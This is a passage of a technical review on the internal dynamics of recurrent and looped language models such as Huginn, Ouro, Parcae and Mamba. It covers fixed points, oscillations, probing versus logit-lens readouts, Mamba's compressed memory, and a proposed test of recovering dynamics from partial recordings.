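Demanding controls are practical in language models. Zhang and colleagues compared the effect of removing the direction in Chameleon-7B with that of removing 20 random ones, scaled so that each removed the same amount of activity. Removing the real direction harmed performance on spatial questions by 15.2 percentage points more than on logic questions, while the average difference for the random directions was −1.9 points. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still gave valid answers after each change, since a broken model also gives different answers.

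Interventions settle the omitted-variable case, because changing unit 1 has no effect and changing unit 2 does. In other cases, the results are harder to interpret. Removing more features can have a smaller effect. In the truth-probe experiment, removing 96 features that ranked high on both lists changed 31 percent of the answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10 percent, because the additional features pushed the answers in the opposite direction. Restoring a signal can also give ambiguous results. Putting the removed signal back into Chameleon-7B one layer later recovered 8 points of accuracy on the route questions, but random directions recovered 6.8 points on average.

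An intervention may also fail because the researchers changed the wrong thing. In the larger Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues removed the supposed image–text direction in 19 combinations of layers and strengths and found no selective effect. They had estimated the direction without passing real images through the model. When they used real images, they got a different direction, and removing it from a block of middle layers lowered accuracy on the route questions from 57.6 to 24 percent but barely changed accuracy on the logic questions.

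Such mistakes are relatively cheap to correct for anyone who can alter a model's activations.

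## Experiments with language models that are themselves recurrent

Most of the language models discussed so far compute each token in a single pass through their layers, so ideas such as attractors and time constants apply to them only loosely. Some newer models contain real recurrence, and researchers can record every unit in them at every step, which no one can do in a brain.

### What recurs in each kind of model

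In an ordinary transformer, activity in a late layer never feeds back into an earlier layer for the same token. It can affect later tokens only through the text the model writes, which becomes its input, and through the results each layer stores and reuses. Those stored results depend only on the text, so the text can serve as the state.

A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, divide such models into a prelude, which turns the text into activations e, a repeated block R, and a coda, which turns the final activations into probabilities. The loop is

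h(t+1) = R(h(t), e)

Here h contains the activations at every token position, so for a text of 100 tokens and a width of 2,048, it has 204,800 numbers. Some models supply e at every loop and others only at the start.

State-space models such as Mamba carry a table of fixed size along the text. At each token, every entry of the table keeps a fraction of its old value and receives something new:

h(t) = a(t) ∘ h(t−1) + input(t)

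The fractions a(t) depend on the token, so the model can keep an entry at one moment and erase it at the next. A fourth kind of model feeds its last layer's activations back in as if they were the next token, which lets it take reasoning steps without writing words.

| Model | One time step | State |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One token | The text so far |
| Looped model | One pass through the block | Activations at all token positions, with e if the model supplies it again |
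| Mamba | One token | A fixed-size table in each layer, plus a few recent inputs |
| Model with wordless reasoning steps | One reasoning step | The text and the reasoning steps so far |

### Looped models that settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 loops and measured how far each layer's activations were from their values at the last loop.

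| Model | Receives the text at every loop | Loops in training | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | Yes | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | Yes | 32 | Settles quickly |
| Parcae 770M | Yes | 8 | Settles quickly |
| Ouro 1.4B | No | 4 | Keeps drifting |

In the models that settle, each layer has its own fixed point. Suppose a block's first layer adds 3 to its input and its second layer halves the result. If the input starts at 0, the first layer outputs 3, 4.5, 5.25, approaching 6, and the second outputs 1.5, 2.25, 2.625, approaching 3. Once the block has settled, the activity alternates between 6 and 3, although neither layer's output changes from one loop to the next. Blayney and colleagues prove that whenever a whole block has reached a fixed point, so has every layer in it.

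These fixed points differ from the line attractor that holds an eye in place, because the text keeps driving the model. A researcher who recorded h but overlooked e could wrongly conclude that the network sustains its activity by itself, as in the earlier example of a unit with an unrecorded constant input.

For models that do not normalise their activations between loops, Blayney and colleagues separate a linear part from the rest of the update:

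x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + nonlinear terms

In the retrofitted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of A has magnitude 0.48, so the linear part alone would shrink any lasting pattern by more than half at each loop. The nonlinear terms could still amplify activity, so this does not guarantee stability.

Blayney and colleagues tested whether the linear part matters by training small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced A. With ρ = 1, the activations kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the 16 loops used in training. With ρ = 0.25, the activations and predictions stayed stable up to 128 loops.

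### How a cycle can look like a fixed point

Whether a looped model appears to be at rest depends on how often one reads its activity. If the activity cycles through 0, 5 and 2, reading every third step gives 0, 0, 0, which looks like a fixed point. Reading every second step gives 0, 2, 5, so the cycle seems to run backwards. Reading every fourth step gives the right order but makes the cycle seem to take four times as long. These are the aliasing errors described earlier for brain recordings.

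The consequences can be worse for a fitted model. If a linear network rotates its activity in a plane by 120 degrees per step, the activity keeps changing but returns to the same state every three steps. In a model fitted to every third step, every point in the plane would look like a fixed point, and the network would seem able to store two continuous quantities.

In a looped model with three layers, reading the activations once per loop means reading only every third layer. This is reasonable for testing whether more loops would change the answer, but it is a mistake for studying what the layers do, because it leaves out two thirds of the calculation.

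### Orbits, drifts and slow oscillations

Some tokens' activations never settle, even when read once per loop. Huginn's developers had noticed some activations that circle, which they called orbits, and others that move steadily in one direction, which they called sliders. Blayney and colleagues looked for both across all the problems in a test set by comparing the activations after each loop with those after the last loop.

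Orbits and sliders were very rare. In Huginn, about 0.02 percent of tokens failed to settle. A long system prompt that described the assistant's personality raised this to 0.14 percent, and 2.8 percent of problems then contained at least one such token. Meaningless padding of the same length gave 0.05 percent, so length alone does not explain the increase. In the retrofitted Llama, the share rounded to zero with every prompt.

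These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. A token counted as settled if its activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with their final values during 90 percent of the loops. That allows an angle of up to 18 degrees, so a small orbit would count as a fixed point.

Oscillations can also fade but still slow a model's convergence. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied two small puzzle-solving models, FPRM and HRM. They approximated each model near a solution with a linear system and found a pattern that faded more slowly than the rest. This pattern changed sign at every step in FPRM and spiralled inward in HRM.

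The slow pattern also drove the others, as in a non-normal network. Patterns that halve at each step would fall to a thousandth of their strength in about ten steps on their own, but would take about 66 if driven by a pattern with an eigenvalue of −0.9. Reading only every second step would hide the sign reversals, and the oscillation would look like a smooth decay by a factor of 0.81 per reading.

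Park and Rusch tested this explanation by reducing the slow pattern once, to half its strength or to zero, without changing anything else, and then letting the original model continue. The other activity changed by almost exactly the predicted amount, and FPRM settled sooner with the same answer when they removed the pattern. But suppressing the oscillation throughout the earlier steps made FPRM worse at its task. The oscillation can therefore be useful while the model is working and only delay settling afterwards.

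This experiment is much cleaner than stimulating neurons in the hypothalamus, because the researchers could change one pattern by a chosen amount and compare the result with a prediction from the model's own equations. However, they applied the test only near solutions and where the oscillation was the slowest pattern, so it does not explain all the oscillations in looped models.

### Training models to reach a fixed point

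Settling would be useful if it let a model run for more loops without losing accuracy. But Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that Ouro's accuracy on school mathematics problems falls by 20.47 percent from its peak after eight loops. They retrained Ouro with a varying number of loops and a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian, which determines whether a small disturbance near a fixed point grows or fades. The drop shrank to 8.26 percent, and the peak improved by 4.01 percent.

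Yang and colleagues estimate only the largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian, because finding all of them would take too much computation for a matrix this large. They measure how much the Jacobian stretches a test direction, which only requires multiplying the matrix by that direction.

A recurrent model's activations can converge to an attractor that gives the wrong answer, so stability doesn't guarantee correctness. In small models that Yang and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers, one way of normalising the activations let them grow until the answers failed, while another kept them bounded but led them to states with wrong answers.

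Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad go further and define the model's output as a fixed point. An ordinary transformer produces a starting state, and a numerical solver then searches for a state that the repeated block leaves unchanged. With training, the starting states moved so close to the fixed point that the researchers could remove the solver with little loss in performance. They call the result an Attractor Model, but a solver can in principle also find unstable fixed points, just as Sussillo and Barak's search found saddles. Showing that a solution is an attractor still requires pushing the state away from it and checking whether the state returns.

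### Reading the steps of a calculation

If a looped model solves a problem step by step, its intermediate results might be readable after each loop. One common method, the logit lens, applies the model's output step to its intermediate activations to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training, but it can find only information already in a form the output step can use.

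Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, used this kind of readout on Huginn and found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, suggest that the readout method may partly explain this result. They trained small looped models on a task with known intermediate steps. Each model receives the links of a ring of 16 nodes in shuffled order and must report which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node.

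A model that ran four layers eight times went through the intermediate nodes in order, roughly one per loop. Models with fewer loops went through several nodes per loop. An ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers could also learn the task at a lower learning rate, but it didn't go through the nodes at a steady pace. When the answer was four steps away, probes found no node beyond the start in its first 25 layers, but found all of them by layer 30.

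Probes found the intermediate nodes in most of the looped models, while the logit lens showed every step in only one training run for each number of loops. Probes could also still detect a node for about two loops after the model had moved on, but the lens missed these earlier nodes because the output step gave them little probability. A negative result from the lens is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't working in steps.

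To check whether the model used the information the probes had read, Sesodia and colleagues copied in activations from a second prompt with the same ring but a different starting node, changing only the positions where the model produces its answer. In two of three models, copying after the second loop or later always produced the second prompt's answer. In the third, this happened only when they copied after the sixth loop or later. The copied activations thus contained what the model needed to finish the walk, as long as the ring stayed the same. When the rings differed, only one of five models combined the two walks as expected.

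It is also possible that Huginn has no such chain. Its training used varying numbers of loops, and ordinary text rarely has one correct intermediate result for each step. Sesodia and colleagues do not claim that the chain would appear without their special task.

In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) found a more abrupt pattern in a looped model with 30 million weights. The model had learned 2,000 invented facts and had to combine up to ten of them. As the number of facts needed rose from one to ten, the loop at which the right answer first ranked highest moved from the first to the fourth. At that loop, the gap between the two highest scores jumped by about 6 to 8 points, while at other loops it typically changed by 0.2 or less.

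The intermediate facts never became readable through the vocabulary. Lam-Muir used the output step rather than trained probes, so the facts may have been present in another form. Likewise, an answer can appear suddenly at the output even if the calculation behind it was gradual.

Models with wordless reasoning steps have been easier to interpret. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied models trained with two methods, Coconut and CODI, each using six reasoning steps. On arithmetic problems, they searched the ten tokens closest to each step's activations for the numbers in a known solution. They found complete solutions in 65 to 93 percent of the problems the models answered correctly. In one example, the solution required adding 30 and 40, and the steps contained 30, 40 and 70 in that order.

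They also changed the numbers in the prompt and checked whether the decoded numbers changed as they should. They found a solution that passed this check for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

On two sets of logic problems, however, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all six steps. Earlier work had credited those steps with searching many possibilities in parallel. The better results apparently came from the training, since a Coconut model trained to answer with and without the steps was equally accurate both ways. It is therefore worth checking that a model needs a step before interpreting it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) calls for controls and causal tests before interpreting such states, and adds that even the result of an intervention can fit several explanations.

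### A part of the state that the output cannot show

One property of the state is invisible to the logit lens by design. Many models normalise their activations just before the output step, which removes their overall size. If h doubles, the scores stay the same. But *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that size can still affect later loops, because a common design updates the state by

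h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t)/size of h(t))

Two states with the same direction receive the same addition, but it turns the larger one less. If the addition has length 1 and is perpendicular to them, it turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees and a state of length 10 by about 6 degrees. A single reading cannot distinguish these states, but two successive readings can if one knows f, for the same reason that two readings of unit 1 revealed unit 2 in network A.

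Training also fails to correct changes in the state that barely affect the predictions. In looped models with 44 and 129 million weights, checking the predictions after every loop did not stop the size of the state from drifting, because the drift had almost no effect on the prediction error.

The size of a network's state can also mislead someone who records the whole network. After Lam-Muir's model had found an answer, its state moved twice as far per loop as before, but its change in direction per loop fell to 6 percent of the earlier value. The raw movement suggests that the calculation was speeding up, while the change in direction suggests that it had nearly finished. Lam-Muir had at first interpreted a dip in the raw movement as a sign of the decision, but withdrew that interpretation when the dip turned out to reflect the state's size.

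### Mamba's state

Mamba has to compress everything it may need later into a table of fixed size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains how it does this on a simple memory task. The model reads pairs of symbols, such as A6 B3 C7, and must output 3 when B appears again.

The obvious solution is a table with a column for each possible key and a row for each possible value, with a 1 wherever the model has seen a pair. For a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, this takes about a million entries. Koren and colleagues found that a simplified Mamba learns a compressed version:

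1. It represents each symbol by a short list of numbers, chosen so that the lists for different symbols are nearly at right angles.
2. For each pair, it multiplies the value's list by the key's list and adds the resulting table to its state.
3. When a key appears again, it multiplies the state by that key's list. The matching pair gives back its value, while the other pairs contribute only a little noise.

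The state looks random because each pair is spread over the whole table. Koren and colleagues used the model's weights to project the state back onto the vocabulary. The original pairs then appeared as bright entries in a nearly empty table.

Because rotating the internal coordinates leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, they compared products of weights in which the rotation cancels out, rather than looking for one expected set of weights. This freedom to rotate is the TJT⁻¹ ambiguity again, with T restricted to rotations. It causes no problem for anyone who has the weights, but someone with only the recorded table would not know which projection to use.

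The theory also predicts when memory fails. For a state with N columns and D useful rows that stores F pairs from a vocabulary of V symbols, the chance of recalling one correctly is about

Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs, 1,024 symbols and 16 columns, 66 rows should give about 98 percent. That is roughly 1,000 numbers instead of a million. Trained models followed this curve closely, and the full Mamba followed a similar one after an adjustment to one constant.

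The simplified model never forgets, so all its eigenvalues are 1, and without input every state is a fixed point. The eigenvalues would show that the model has a lasting memory, but not what it stores or how to retrieve it. In the full Mamba, time constants change from token to token. An entry that keeps 0.9 of its value has a time constant of about ten tokens, but the next token can reduce that fraction to nearly zero. A linear model with fixed time constants would therefore be the wrong kind of model to fit.

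Even studies with full access to a model can omit its recurrent state. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the activations that Mamba passes between layers, but not to its recurrent state, the table that carries its memory.

### Activity recorded during text generation

The study most like a neural recording experiment used an ordinary transformer. In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) recorded activity in GPT-2-medium while it wrote 256 tokens. They randomly chose 32 of the 1,024 units in each of four layers and treated the resulting 128 series like brain signals. They then computed an index that combines how long fluctuations persist with how much the units' synchrony varies.

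The average index was 0.41 when the prompt asked for reasoning, −0.19 when the researchers made the choice of words very random, and −0.58 when the prompt asked for repetition. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between the first two conditions. This is odd because the reported averages and standard errors imply an even clearer difference between reasoning and repetition.

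Such an index can show that activity has different statistics in different conditions, but not that the model's internal dynamics differ, because the text differs too. For example, a model that repeats one word keeps receiving the same input, which will affect its activations.

In one experiment, Ugail and Howard removed attention heads from layers 20 to 23 but recorded layers 1 to 10, and the index fell from 0.41 to 0.17. Late layers in a transformer don't feed back into early ones, so the damage could reach the recorded units only through the words the model wrote, as Ugail and Howard acknowledge. In the two earliest recorded layers, the damaged model scored higher than the intact one. Replaying the same text through both models would have removed any difference in the recorded layers.

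Keeping only a quarter of the recorded units changed the order of the conditions only slightly. This fits Gao and Ganguli's argument about random samples, but a measurement can be stable without capturing the mechanism.

### The test that would settle the comparison

None of these experiments tests whether a recurrent language model's known dynamics can be recovered from only part of the model. Ugail and Howard recorded a small sample but had no known dynamics to recover, while the studies of looped models computed the dynamics from the whole model. Researchers could record a small sample of a looped model's units and compare the dynamics they recover with those computed from the whole model, which would be the same kind of test that Qian and colleagues applied to simulated circuits.

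The Parcae models with an adjustable ρ would be good teachers, because one version accumulates its activity and another quickly forgets it. The test could proceed as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian of each full model near its fixed point, or along its path if it never settles. This gives the true time constants, including the effect of the nonlinear terms.
2. Start each model from many states and record 5 percent of its units at every loop.
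3. Fit the usual students to these recordings: a regression with one unit per recorded unit, a small latent variable model, and a model that uses several past loops.
4. Compare the students' time constants and fixed points with the true ones, and check whether they predict the effect of a push that was not in the recordings.
5. Repeat the test with more units, with a sample that changes between runs, with only every third loop, and without telling the students about the repeated text input.

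If students of the forgetful model showed a slow pattern that the model's own Jacobian lacks, the false attractors found in simulated circuits would have appeared in a language model too. If the students showed no such pattern, it would be worth checking how non-normal the model is, because Qian and colleagues proved that time constants are not exaggerated when the network is normal.

Mamba would provide a simple test of inferred connections. Each entry of its state table depends on its own past and the input, but not directly on the other entries. So if the text is fixed in advance, any connection a regression finds between entries in the same layer is false.

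A small calculation suggests that such errors are likely. Suppose one entry keeps 0.9 of its value at each token, another keeps 0.5, and both receive the same unrecorded input, which keeps 0.8 of its value. Even with unlimited data, the regression gives a connection of 0.51 from the second entry to the first, although the true connection is zero. It also estimates that the second entry keeps 1.01 of its value instead of 0.5, so that entry appears not to decay at all.

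Real text would make the test harder to interpret, because Mamba's fractions change with every token. Looped models settle so quickly that each run provides only a short recording. Researchers can compensate by starting the model from thousands of different states, which takes little compute in a language model but is impossible in an animal.
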